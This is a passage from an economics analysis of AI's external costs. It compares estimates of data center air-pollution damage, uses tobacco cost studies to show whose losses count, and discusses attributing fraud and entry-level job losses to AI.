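Muller attributes 15 percent of data center electricity to AI, a share he takes from a 2025 report he credits to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That share amounts to 38 terawatt-hours and $3.7 billion of damage. The damage would equal 2.4 percent of the economic gain if AI raised US gross domestic product by 0.5 percent, or about $154 billion, and 12 percent of the gain if AI raised it by only 0.1 percent.

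The 15 percent figure is now too low. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects servers built for AI to use 31 percent of the world's data center electricity in 2026, or 175 of 565 terawatt-hours, up from 95 of 447 in 2025. The news site DIGIT reproduces these figures. Gartner lists the electricity used for cooling and other infrastructure separately. Dividing it in proportion to server use would raise AI's share to 33 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

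A proportional split probably assigns AI too much of the cooling. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cooling and power losses added 14.5 percent to the electricity that computers used at AI facilities in 2024, compared with 45 percent across all data centers.

The best current figure for AI's share of US data center electricity is about one-third. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, Gartner expects dedicated AI data centers to use 68 of the 204 terawatt-hours consumed by US data centers in 2026. The figure covers whole facilities but omits AI work in ordinary data centers. The next table applies different shares to Muller's total for 2025.

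| AI share | Basis | Damage | As a share of a 0.5% GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Muller | $3.7 billion | 2.4% |
| 21% | World, 2025, servers only | $5.2 billion | 3.4% |
| 33% | US, 2026, dedicated AI data centers | $8.1 billion | 5.3% |
| 47% | World, 2026, with proportional cooling | $11.6 billion | 7.5% |
| 55% | US, 2030, servers only (Smith and colleagues) | $13.5 billion | 8.8% |

Total electricity use is also growing. The growth rates in Smith and colleagues' report imply that US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, will use about 302 terawatt-hours in 2026. At Muller's average of $98 per megawatt-hour, generating one-third of that electricity would cause about $10 billion of damage. Gartner's lower figure of 68 terawatt-hours would put the damage at about $7 billion.

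The cost for a single user is tiny. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that a thousand tokens take half a watt-hour, which puts the damage at about 5 cents per million tokens. This figure will soon be out of date. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

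Muller concludes that the damage is small relative to AI's possible benefits. This holds even if AI accounts for a larger share of the damage, provided the gain is 0.5 percent of GDP. But he assumes that gain, and the forecasts he cites are for 2030, while the damage is for 2025, when data centers used far less electricity. GDP is also a flawed measure of benefit, partly because it includes spending to replace worn-out chips.

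Even a correct comparison with GDP would not show whether reducing the pollution is worth the cost. Suppose a data center produces $1 billion of benefits and $60 million of pollution damage, and cleaner electricity would prevent most of the damage for an extra $20 million. Building the data center and buying the cleaner electricity are both worthwhile. Damage per megawatt-hour is more useful than any ratio to GDP for deciding whether to buy the cleaner electricity.

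### Why Han and colleagues find more harm from air pollution

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024; originally titled *The Unpaid Toll*) covers damage to health but not to the climate. It starts from state-level estimates of data center electricity use, which total 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, and divides the grid into 14 regions. If data centers use 5 percent of a region's electricity, the paper reduces emissions from all the region's power plants by 5 percent in COBRA and records how much health improves. Unlike Muller, it counts illness and the exhaust from backup diesel generators.

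They estimate 433 deaths and $6.7 billion of health damage in 2023 (range $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion). Power plants account for all but $0.5 billion of the damage. For 2028, they project $11.7 billion if data centers use 325 terawatt-hours and $20.9 billion if they use 580. The higher scenario includes about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Smith and colleagues now forecast 464 terawatt-hours for 2028, which would put the damage at about $17 billion.

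Muller lists several ways his study differs from theirs. He uses 2025 electricity data instead of 2023 data, works from individual sites instead of state totals, includes planned facilities, and focuses on current damage instead of a forecast. None of these differences explains why he finds less air pollution damage ($4.6 billion) from 42 percent more electricity.

Han and colleagues estimate damage of about $38 per megawatt-hour, and Muller estimates $18. The gap seems to come more from the dollar value per death than from the number of deaths. Han and colleagues' results imply about 2.5 deaths per terawatt-hour and damage of $15.4 million per death, which includes the cost of illness. Muller's imply about 1.8 deaths per terawatt-hour if he values each at $10 million. The choice of β could also close the gap, since Muller's estimate rises to $43 when he uses a steeper link between particles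 and deaths.

Muller's emissions data are more current than the COBRA projections used by Han and colleagues, which reflect regulations as of May 2018, a limitation they acknowledge as a substantial source of uncertainty. But Han and colleagues account for health effects more completely. Applying their $38 to Muller's electricity total would raise his overall estimate from $24.6 billion to about $29.5 billion, a smaller change than many that come from the social cost of carbon.

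Masley argues that Han and colleagues' paper can easily lead readers to overestimate the national harm. The paper's comparison supports this, since data centers caused only 1.3 percent of the health damage from burning fuel in US power plants, factories and buildings in 2023. But the damage is uneven, with households in the worst-affected county bearing about seven times the national average. Several counties in West Virginia also rank high, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in Virginia.

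The damage from backup generators depends on how often they run. Han and colleagues estimate that generators in Virginia would cause $220 million to $300 million in damage a year if they emitted 10 percent of the permitted amount. Actual emissions in 2023 were about 7 percent of that amount, which would reduce the damage to between $154 million and $210 million. A long blackout that pushed emissions to the full permitted amount would cause $2.2 billion to $3.0 billion in damage.

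### The weakest links

Both studies assign data centers the average emissions of their region, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to build one is its marginal emissions, meaning those from the extra electricity generated to supply it. If half of a region's electricity comes from nuclear plants already running at full power and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the average is 0.2 tons per megawatt-hour. A new data center would make the gas plants burn more, so its marginal emissions would be 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour.

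Marginal emissions are hard to estimate over several years. New demand may lead utilities to build solar farms, or it may lead them to keep old coal plants open, which Han and colleagues report is already happening. Where the law caps total emissions, extra demand may only raise the price of permits. The damage from growth could therefore be higher or lower than Muller's estimate.

Han and colleagues used marginal rates in a simulation of a technology company's 13 US data center locations. Moving computing work to the places and times where it would do the least harm to health reduced estimated health damage by 26 percent, from $393 million to $290 million, and carbon emissions by less than 1 percent. Minimizing carbon instead raised health damage by 3 percent, so a company that tracks only carbon could increase harm to health.

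A regional average misses the exhaust from on-site gas turbines, which more developers are installing to avoid waiting for a grid connection. *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks*, from the Washington policy group EESI, counts more than 90 gigawatts planned or under construction. IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centers by 2030, and its satellite tracking found that work had begun on about a fifth of US projects. Running nonstop, 15 gigawatts would generate 131 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of Muller's total for 2025, though spare capacity would reduce this.

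*Analyzing air pollution health economic risks from AI data centers*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, estimates that the turbines at one site in Loudoun County, Virginia, cause $53 million to $99 million in health damage a year. Muller's average for air pollution is about $1.6 million per site, although many of his sites are small. County-level models also miss the exposure of a turbine's nearest neighbors, because nitrogen dioxide, which can trigger asthma attacks, falls off within a few hundred meters, according to Masley.

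Neither total includes chip manufacturing, so both are too low by an unknown amount. Han and colleagues leave it out because companies publish too little data. COBRA also covers only the contiguous United States, while Taiwan produces most advanced AI chips.

Water is also missing, and no single price per gallon would be right. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) studies the local side of this problem for data centers and public water systems. Drawing a gallon from a full reservoir may cost the neighbors nothing, while drawing a gallon on the hottest day of a drought may require a town to expand its pipes and treatment plant. An estimate would have to compare each site's peak demand with the spare capacity of its water system, and count only the costs that the site's water bill does not cover.

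### Which AI harms have a measured pathway

An impact pathway requires a measured dose (the amount of exposure) and a measured response to that dose. Of the six AI harms in the opening table, only power-plant pollution has both.

| Harm | Dose | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Power-plant pollution | Tons emitted; micrograms in the air | Deaths per microgram, from long-term studies |
| Fraud | AI's role in most scams is unknown | Extra losses per unit of AI help are unknown |
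| Lost entry-level jobs | Firms' use of AI, known roughly | Effect on hiring is in dispute |
| Eroded skills | Hours of use, which developers can log | Long-term loss of skill is mostly unmeasured |
| Dependence on chatbots | Hours of use, which developers can log | Average effect could be good or bad |
| Unreliable information | AI-written text is hard to identify | No accepted measure of harm per false article |

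Fraud victims know how much money they lost, but nobody has a reliable count of how much of that loss AI made possible. For eroded skills and dependence, developers could report how long people use their products, but nobody has a counterpart to β that links an hour of use to a later loss of skill or well-being. Researchers estimated β for fine particles by following people for years in places with different levels of pollution. A similar study of chatbots would need usage records from several companies and repeated tests of the same people, including some who rarely use AI.

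## Whose losses count and what they are worth, as argued over tobacco

Even if researchers could measure how much harm an hour with a chatbot does, they would still have to decide whether to count it, because it falls mainly on the person who chose to use the chatbot. The same question arises for cigarettes, though not for soot, which nobody chooses to breathe. Economists' estimates of what cigarettes cost range from a net saving to about $40 a pack, mostly because they count losses to different people.

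### Whether smokers pay their way

Manning, Keeler and Newhouse (1989) asked whether smokers cover the costs they impose on everyone else. Most of these costs pass through shared funds such as health insurance, pensions and taxes. When a smoker and a nonsmoker pay the same premium for group health insurance, the nonsmoker helps pay the smoker's hospital bills. Pensions shift money from smokers to nonsmokers, because a smoker who dies at 66 may have paid in for 40 years and drawn almost nothing.

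The study adds up these effects over a lifetime and discounts them to present value. As Viscusi describes it, the baseline is a "non-smoking smoker", an imaginary person who resembles the smoker in every respect except smoking. Without that adjustment, the study would count differences that come from smokers' lower average income or schooling as effects of smoking.

Manning and colleagues concluded that the cigarette excise taxes of the time probably covered the costs smokers imposed on others, while alcohol taxes covered only about half of the costs drinkers imposed. They added that a government might still want higher cigarette taxes to reduce the number of adolescent smokers. Gruber and Koszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, give the study's estimate of the net external cost as about 16 cents a pack in 1986.

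Viscusi reworked the estimates for 1993 and adjusted them for the lower tar content of newer cigarettes. The table gives his results at a 3 percent discount rate; at 5 percent, the net saving becomes a net cost.

| Item | Cost to others per pack | How smoking changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care before age 65 | +$0.37 | Smokers are ill more often |
| Medical care from age 65 | +$0.18 | Surviving smokers are sicker, but fewer survive |
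| Sick leave | +$0.01 | Employers pay for more days off |
| Group life insurance | +$0.14 | Policies pay out sooner |
| Fires | +$0.02 | Insurers pay for the damage |
| Lost taxes on earnings | +$0.40 | Workers who die early stop paying in |
| Nursing homes | −$0.23 | Fewer smokers live long enough to need one |
| Pensions and Social Security | −$1.19 | Smokers draw benefits for fewer years |
| Net | −$0.30 | |

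The costs to others come to $1.12 a pack and the savings to $1.42, so smokers save others 30 cents a pack, on top of the 53 cents they paid in cigarette taxes at the time. Without the savings on pensions, they would cost others 89 cents a pack. Viscusi writes that, taken at face value, the result implies that the government should subsidize smoking. He estimated the costs of second-hand smoke separately and still found that taxes exceeded external costs.

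Manning and colleagues asked about fairness between smokers and everyone else, and this arithmetic suits that question. It cannot show whether smoking leaves society better or worse off. An uncollected pension is a transfer from the smoker to the pension fund, but the arithmetic counts only the fund's gain. It also leaves out the smoker's lost years of life.

### Adding the smoker and the family

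Frank Sloan and four colleagues took a wider view in *The Price of Smoking* (2004), which follows people who smoke at age 24 through the rest of their lives. Duke University's *Smoking's Real Cost Reaches $40 Per Pack Over Lifetime, Duke Study Concludes* (2004) reports their main result, a cost of nearly $40 a pack, of which smokers themselves bear about $33, their families $5.44 and other people $1.44.

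Donald Taylor, one of the book's authors, breaks down the smoker's share on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. Shortened life accounts for $20.28, with each lost year valued at $100,000. Lost wages add $5.10, disability $3.44 and the smoker's own medical bills only $0.24. The cigarettes cost $3.12. Smokers also lose $2.37 in pensions and Social Security, but their life insurance pays out $1.78 more than their premiums justify.

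The figure of $1.44 for other people is after subtracting 76 cents of cigarette tax, according to The Incidental Economist's *The cost of smoking-IV (external costs)*. Before tax, Sloan and colleagues find that smokers cost others about $2.20 a pack, whereas Viscusi finds that they save others 30 cents.

Life insurance explains most of the gap. Viscusi counted only group policies, at 14 cents, while the later study puts the subsidy from nonsmokers at $1.78. It also estimates about $1.00 for sick leave and lower productivity, compared with Viscusi's 1 cent. Without life insurance, the cost to others would be a little over 40 cents, less than the tax. Whether the tax covers the costs smokers impose on others therefore depends heavily on the life insurance market, where insurers could end the subsidy by charging smokers more.

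Both studies find large pension savings because so many smokers die before they retire. Of 100,000 men who smoke at 24, about 74,600 reach 65, compared with 87,500 of those who never smoked. The later study's figures also confirm that these savings are a transfer, whereas no one gains the $20.28 counted for lost life. Of the $2.37 that the smoker forgoes, $0.29 goes to the family in survivors' benefits, other people save $2.06, and the remaining 2 cents is rounding.

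The early deaths of spouses account for $5.20 of the family's $5.44. Economists usually treat such losses as internal, on the theory that a household weighs everyone's interests before one of its members smokes. The Incidental Economist's *The cost of smoking-III (quasi-external cost)* gives the example of a wife who smokes and a husband who gets an extra round of golf in return. Taylor rejects the theory for children, who cannot bargain, and doubts it for couples, since about half of marriages end.

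Viscusi accepts the theory, and it has a large effect on his results. He cites estimates that second-hand smoke at home causes 800 deaths a year from lung cancer and between 3,240 and 10,800 from heart disease. He considers the heart disease figures highly speculative, but he would leave these deaths out of the external total even if the figures were certain.

The same choice determines whether harm before birth is counted. Evans, Ringel and Stech estimate that smoking during pregnancy costs 42 to 72 cents a pack, which is more than the entire external cost in several earlier studies. Part of that cost is hospital care and special education, so insurers and taxpayers bear some of it even if one regards the baby's own losses as a family matter. Taylor has the better argument, because the bargaining between adults that can justify leaving out some of a spouse's losses has no equivalent for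 a child.

### Harm that people do to themselves

Viscusi would also leave out smokers' own losses, because he finds that smokers know the risk and accept it. In a 1985 national survey, smokers guessed that 37 in 100 smokers would get lung cancer, while scientific estimates ranged from 5 to 10. Smokers aged 16 to 21 guessed 45. Smokers also accept risky jobs for less extra pay, at $26,100 for each expected injury, compared with $47,900 for the average worker and $83,200 for nonsmokers who wear seat belts. Viscusi adds that a mistaken belief about the risk does no harm if the person would still have smoked knowing the truth.

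Jonathan Gruber replies in the policy magazine Regulation (2002) that young smokers may understand cancer and still misjudge addiction. More than three-quarters of smokers start before they turn 19. Among high school seniors who smoke, 56 percent say they will quit within five years, but only 31 percent do. Expecting to quit made little difference among those who smoked more than a pack a day. Five years later, 74 percent of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to continue. Adults also struggle to quit, and more than half of serious attempts fail within a week.

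The two sets of evidence are compatible. Viscusi asked what happens to 100 smokers, while Gruber's figures concern whether a particular teenager will still be a smoker. The second question matters more for judging whether the first cigarette was an informed choice, because a teenager who expects to quit at 22 can believe every health warning and still think that none applies.

Gruber and Koszegi build the problem into a model of self-control. In the standard model of addiction, a smoker weighs all future harm consistently. In theirs, the smoker multiplies everything after the present month by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. When the smoker compares two future months, β cancels out, so quitting next month looks sensible. But when next month arrives, β applies to everything after it, and the smoker puts off quitting again.

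To estimate the harm to be corrected, they value the life of a 40-year-old worker at $6.8 million and assume that smokers lose six years at the end of life. Spread over all the packs a person smokes, the loss comes to $35.64 a pack. If β is 0.9, the smoker ignores a tenth of that, or $3.56.

The ideal tax is lower than $3.56, because smokers who foresee their own weakness already cut back today to avoid feeding tomorrow's craving. If one ignores ordinary discounting from month to month, Gruber and Koszegi's formula for the tax is

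T = (1 − β)H × [1 − (1 − f)(1 + a)]/[1 − (1 − f)(1 + (1 − β)a)]

where H is the harm per pack, f is the share of the habit that fades each month, and a measures how strongly past smoking increases present smoking. With f = 0.6 and a = 0.7, the tax is about $2. Gruber gives a range of $1 to $2 for mild self-control problems and $5 to $10 for severe ones.

An internality is therefore much smaller than all the harm that smokers do to themselves. Viscusi would count none of the smoker's own losses, while Gruber and Koszegi would count the part that the smoker fails to weigh. The $33 from Sloan and colleagues is the smoker's whole loss, with nothing subtracted for enjoyment. Taylor points out that a lifetime of smoking would have to give a rational smoker at least $141,181 of benefit to be worthwhile.

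The size of β is the weak point. Laboratory experiments support some degree of impatience, but moving from $2 to $10 a pack requires knowing how much. Gruber's best evidence from outside the laboratory is a study with Sendhil Mullainathan, which found that smokers in the United States and Canada reported greater well-being when cigarette taxes rose, whereas a rational smoker should have been worse off. Gruber concedes that the study was not an ideal experiment.

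A reply from the Cato Institute objects on principle. Its author would also prefer not to smoke, but wants that to be a free choice rather than the result of a tax. More evidence about β would not settle this disagreement, because someone can believe that people make harmful mistakes and still deny that the government should correct them.

### Subtracting lost enjoyment

The same dispute affects estimates of the benefits of tobacco rules. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed extending its authority to more tobacco products in 2014, it cut the estimated health benefits by 70 percent to account for the pleasure people would lose by not smoking.

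Economists have a reason to make some deduction for lost enjoyment. Suppose a well-informed adult knows that smoking a pack carries an expected loss of life worth $35 and buys it anyway. The enjoyment must be worth more than $35 plus the price, so a rule that stops the purchase leaves the smoker worse off. On this reasoning, the deduction for such smokers should exceed 100 percent of the health gain. But if the same adult buys the pack to escape withdrawal, the enjoyment may be worth very little.

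Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* argues for counting adults' lost enjoyment in full, though not children's. The FDA had cited Gruber's research to support an earlier deduction for graphic warnings on cigarette packs. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Gruber called the agency's approach "really a misapplication of my work."

In a paper for the US health department, Cutler, Jessup and colleagues look for smokers whose choices are likely to reflect what they want. They choose two groups, smokers without nicotine dependence and smokers aged 30 to 45 who graduated from college. They use the value these people place on smoking to estimate what others lose by quitting, and they subtract this loss from the health gains. It comes to 20 to 25 percent of the gains for people who go on missing cigarettes, and less for those who suffer only withdrawal.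 People who never start lose nothing, because they never acquire the taste.

If a rule brings $1,000 of better health to each person it affects, the FDA's method would count $300 of it. Cutler and colleagues would count $750 to $800 for a quitter with a lasting sense of loss and $1,000 for a teenager who never starts. Their method is the most defensible of these because it rests on observed choices and treats the quitter and the teenager differently. Its main risk is that it applies college graduates' valuations to poorer smokers, who may have less access to other pleasures.

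### The user, the family and strangers in the case of AI

The same three groups appear when someone relies on an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, or when a student has a model do their coursework. Whether such use is harmful on average is still disputed. The table shows who would bear the losses if it is.

| Who loses | AI companion | Student's coursework |
|---|---|---|
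| User | Sleep, money and friendships | Skills, and earnings that depend on them |
| Family | A partner's company; a parent's time and worry | Tuition that buys less learning |
| Strangers | Insurers and taxpayers who pay for treatment | Clients who rely on weak skills; employers who can no longer trust grades; taxpayers |

Only the last row counts in an account of external costs. A man who gives up his friends for an AI companion, goes to work as usual and never sees a therapist would add nothing to the total, however unhappy he became. An analyst who assumed that couples bargain would leave out his wife's losses too. That assumption is weaker here than for cigarettes, because a wife can smell smoke but may not know about a private conversation on a phone.

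If the student's lost skills reduce lifetime earnings by $100,000 in present value, and a quarter of those earnings would have gone to tax, the external account would record $25,000 in lost tax and omit the other $75,000. It should also include the errors that a less capable nurse or engineer makes at work. *Cognitive Debt* describes this as the gap between a skill's value to its owner and its value to everyone.

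An account that includes users' losses must also include their gains. Some lonely people find comfort in an AI companion, and some students learn more with a model's help. A rule that takes a companion away from a devoted user causes a loss, as quitting does for a smoker, but a rule that prevents a child from starting does not cause that loss.

Researchers could test whether people misjudge their own AI use and its effects without deciding how anyone ought to live. They could ask users of AI companions how many hours they expect to spend next month and compare the answers with the developer's logs. They could ask students to predict their scores on an exam without AI and then give them the exam. People who set daily limits and keep overriding them would show the same conflict as smokers who promise to quit. If adults predict their own use and its effects well, the case for counting their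 losses as an internality is weak. For children, the tobacco evidence favors counting the full loss, less any benefit they receive.

### Putting a price on privacy, discrimination and trust

Many of these losses have no market price. Economists can value them by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to prevent a loss, or by willingness to accept, the least a person would take to put up with it. The extra wages workers require for dangerous jobs measure willingness to accept. The two amounts should be close for small risks and cheap goods, but they can be far apart for losses that money cannot easily make up for, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand.

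A user might pay $3 a month to keep an AI company from storing private conversations, yet refuse $10,000 to let them be published. Which figure to use depends on who has the right to decide. If the conversations belong to the user, the company should have to buy them, and willingness to accept is the correct measure. If the company may do as it likes with them, the user has to pay for protection, and the correct measure is willingness to pay. Economics cannot settle who holds the right. The conversations may also describe friends who never agreed to anything, and their losses are external whoever holds it.

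When people's purchases don't reveal how much they value something, economists use surveys. A survey describes a change, such as a lower chance of a data leak, and asks respondents whether they would pay a stated sum for it through a tax or a bill. Different respondents see different sums, and the share who agree to each sum traces out a demand curve. The answers are hypothetical, and respondents may be willing to pay about as much to prevent a small leak as a large one. The results are more believable when respondents understand the loss and have faced similar choices.

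Asking people what they would pay to avoid a harm is a poor way to measure the harm of discrimination. Suppose a hiring model rejects a qualified woman and the employer hires an equally capable man. He gains the wages she loses, so the dollar total barely changes, even though she was wronged. Asking what she would pay to avoid this treats equal treatment as something she has to buy, and a consistent survey would also have to count what a prejudiced employer would pay to keep discriminating. Faivre and Cen suggest that harms to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. A company can continue a taxed activity if it pays the tax, but companies cannot legally pay for permission to discriminate.

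Public trust has no individual owner, and few people could say what a small decline in it is worth to them. Analysts can instead count the effects of the decline, such as the hours people spend checking whether a video is real. They should not add a survey estimate of what trust is worth, because respondents may already have included those hours in their answers. Some loss of trust is also useful. If half the product reviews on a website are fake, readers are better off when they stop believing them, and the harm comes from the fake reviews rather than the loss of trust.

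Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so an unadjusted total gives more weight to what rich people dislike. Some economists correct for this by multiplying each person's loss by a weight

w = (Y/y)^e

where Y is average income, y is the person's income, and e measures how quickly an extra dollar matters less as income rises. If e = 1, a $100 loss to someone with half the average income counts as $200. Using one value of a statistical life for everyone, as the US Department of Transportation does, makes a similar correction without stating it.

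Giving more weight to poorer people can count for or against a cigarette tax, because the weight has to apply to their gains as well as their losses. The poorest quarter of the population spends 3.2 percent of its income on cigarettes and the richest quarter spends 0.4 percent, so the tax looks harsh on poorer people. But Gruber estimates that poorer smokers respond about three times as strongly to price, so they also receive more of the health benefit.

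### Whether to price lives and rights at all

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject much of this exercise in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that life, health and nature are not commodities, and that giving them dollar values misstates why people protect them. A worker who accepts a small risk for higher pay has not agreed to let a factory impose the same risk on a neighbor. They also warn that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot price, while still counting the costs of regulation.

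Defenders of pricing reply that every decision implies a price. If a government adopts a safety rule that costs $5 million for each death it prevents and rejects one that costs $50 million, it has acted as though preventing a death is worth between $5 million and $50 million. Stating the value openly helps officials avoid spending $50 million to prevent one death when the same money could prevent ten.

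This reply is persuasive for small risks spread over many people, where a government with a limited budget must choose among ways of saving lives. It is much weaker for rights. A ban on discrimination has a cost, and one could calculate the price it implies, but legislators did not base the ban on a survey that put the benefit above that price. For such harms, an account can report how often violations occur and leave the limit to the law.

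Reporting physical quantities beside dollars answers part of the objection. An account of AI companions could list the number of users, their hours of use, and the cases of self-harm or treatment linked to use, separately for adults and children. An account of a hiring model could give the rate at which it wrongly rejects qualified people in each group. Either account would add dollar values only where evidence supports them. The same standard should apply to the costs of regulation, which EPA kept reporting in dollars when it stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of cleaner air.

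Physical counts also let people judge whether a safeguard is worth buying without agreeing on an exact price for the harm. Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million and prevent the exposure of a million people's private conversations. It is worth buying if preventing each person's exposure is worth more than $50. Readers who disagree about the exact value may still agree that it is higher than $50.

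## Attributing harm to AI after deployment

An account of AI's harms should attribute to AI only the losses that would not have happened without it. People committed fraud, lost jobs, became depressed and forgot skills long before chatbots existed. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty attributing lung cancer to smoking, because the disease also kills people who never smoked. They estimated an attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure.

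### How the attributable fraction works

Suppose a population of N people includes a share p with some harmful exposure. An unexposed person has a risk R of falling ill, and exposure multiplies that risk by RR, the relative risk. The exposed group then has N × p × R × RR cases and the unexposed group has N × (1 − p) × R. Together they have N × R × [1 + p(RR − 1)] cases, whereas without the exposure there would be only N × R. Dividing the difference by the total gives

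AF = p(RR − 1)/[1 + p(RR − 1)]

If the normal risk is 10 percent and 20 percent of 10,000 people have an exposure with a relative risk of 1.5, the 2,000 exposed people have 300 cases instead of 200, and the other 8,000 have 800. The exposure accounts for 100 of the 1,100 cases, or 9.1 percent. With a relative risk of 1.2, it would account for 40 of 1,040 cases, or 3.8 percent.

US health agencies used this method to estimate deaths from smoking. They calculated a fraction for each disease, with separate terms for current and former smokers, and multiplied it by the number of deaths from that disease. The relative risks came largely from an American Cancer Society study that followed more than a million adults. In that study, men who smoked were about 23 times as likely to die of lung cancer as men who had never smoked. If 20 percent of men smoke, the formula attributes 81 percent of their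 lung cancer deaths to smoking. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking caused about 480,000 deaths a year from all diseases, including deaths from second-hand smoke.

The formula attributes the whole relative risk to the exposure, although smokers may differ from nonsmokers in other ways. This hardly matters for lung cancer. Even if other differences had doubled the measured relative risk from a true value of 11.5, smoking would still account for 68 percent of the deaths. But a small difference between users and nonusers could fully account for a relative risk of 1.2.

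### When almost everyone is exposed

As p approaches 1, the formula approaches (RR − 1)/RR. The formula is still valid, but researchers have few unexposed people left from whom to estimate RR, and those people are probably unusual. An office worker who has never used a chatbot may be close to retirement or have strong views about technology, and either could affect the outcome.

Errors also grow as more people use a product. Suppose a product is harmless, but hidden differences between users and nonusers give it a relative risk of 1.1. The formula wrongly attributes 2 percent of cases to the product if 20 percent of people use it, and 8 percent if 90 percent do.

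A different error arises when AI harms people who don't use it. Comparing users with nonusers then underestimates the harm, because the nonusers' rate is higher than it would be without AI. Suppose that without AI, 10 in 100 people would fall for a false news story in a given month. With AI, 12 in 100 nonusers and 15 in 100 users do, and 80 percent of people are users. Comparing the two groups gives a relative risk of 1.25 and an attributable fraction of 17 percent. But the overall rate has risen from 10 to 14.4 in 100, so AI accounts for 31 percent of cases.

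### Other ways to make the comparison

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who gets a tool, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. When nearly everyone already has the tool, researchers can pay a random half of its users to give it up for a while. Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in 2018 and found that four weeks without it slightly improved people's well-being. Such trials are usually too short to reveal slow harm. They also miss effects on nonusers, because a person who gives up chatbots for a month still receives AI-written scams.

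A staggered rollout reaches some places before others. Researchers compare the change where the tool has arrived with the change where people are still waiting:

Effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T is the average outcome in places with the tool, C is the average in places without it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. If errors rise from 5 to 8 percent in offices that adopt an AI tool and from 5 to 6 percent in the others, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if errors in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Developers could make such comparisons possible by releasing a feature in randomly chosen regions first, but they usually launch in most of the world at once.

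Researchers can also compare groups with more and less exposure, such as occupations that AI can largely perform and occupations that it cannot. This method works even when nobody is unexposed, but it measures the gap between groups instead of the total effect. If employment falls by 6 percent in exposed occupations and rises by 2 percent in the rest because displaced workers move there, the gap is 8 percentage points, which is larger than the 6 percent loss in exposed occupations.

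Developers' own tests cannot replace these designs. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output, which may be inaccurate or biased, from the long-term results of people using it. Standard benchmarks measure only the output, since they mostly score single answers. The paper recommends field tests with people who use AI in ordinary settings. These tests would show how behavior changes, but attributing the change to AI would still require a comparison group.

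### Fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most detailed count of fraud involving AI. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labeled 22,364 of them (2.2 percent) "AI related," and these accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3 percent).

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading bot" may mention AI even if the scammer never used any, while someone who spends months messaging a chatbot they believe is a person has no reason to mention AI.

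An equivalent version of the attributable fraction shows what is missing:

AF = c(RR − 1)/RR

Here c is the share of losses that involve AI, and (RR − 1)/RR is the share of those losses that would not have happened without AI. The complaints do not show either share. If c is 4.3 percent and half of those losses would have happened anyway, AI is responsible for about $450 million. If c is 30 percent and four-fifths of those losses would have happened anyway, the figure is about $1.25 billion.

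Losses average about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI, twice the average in other complaints. Most of this difference comes from the type of crime, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. Investment scams take far more per victim than most other frauds, and they make up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Among investment scams alone, the average loss is $145,000 in complaints that mention AI and $117,000 in the others. In romance and technical support scams, losses are smaller in complaints that mention AI than in the rest.

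The main alternative explanation is that online fraud was already growing fast. Reported losses rose 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. Losses rose 21, 33 and 26 percent in the next three years. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have leveled off, but the trend alone is not evidence of that. The AI label doesn't help answer this question, because the FBI's figures for older victims show that the label was not in use in 2023 or 2024.

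Investment complaints that mention AI account for $632 million in losses, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The FBI interprets this gap as a sign that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would look the same if most scammers didn't use AI.

The largest figures come from skipping attribution. Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*, a report from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, list $148 billion of losses from online scams and cybercrime in 2025 without separating AI's share. That is 166 times the losses in complaints that mention AI. They also state that six crimes go unreported for every one that victims report. Seven times the FBI's total for reported losses is $146 billion, so the $148 billion is about what results from assuming that unreported crimes cost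 as much on average as reported ones. Victims probably report large losses more often than small ones, which would make an estimate based on that assumption too high.

### Entry-level jobs and layoffs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares employment across occupations using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed. The estimate accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed steady or grew, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks instead of assisting with them.

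The main rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just as technology companies were regretting their pandemic hiring. Beginners are usually hurt first when firms stop hiring. The result still holds with technology firms excluded, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because other office employers also cut back.

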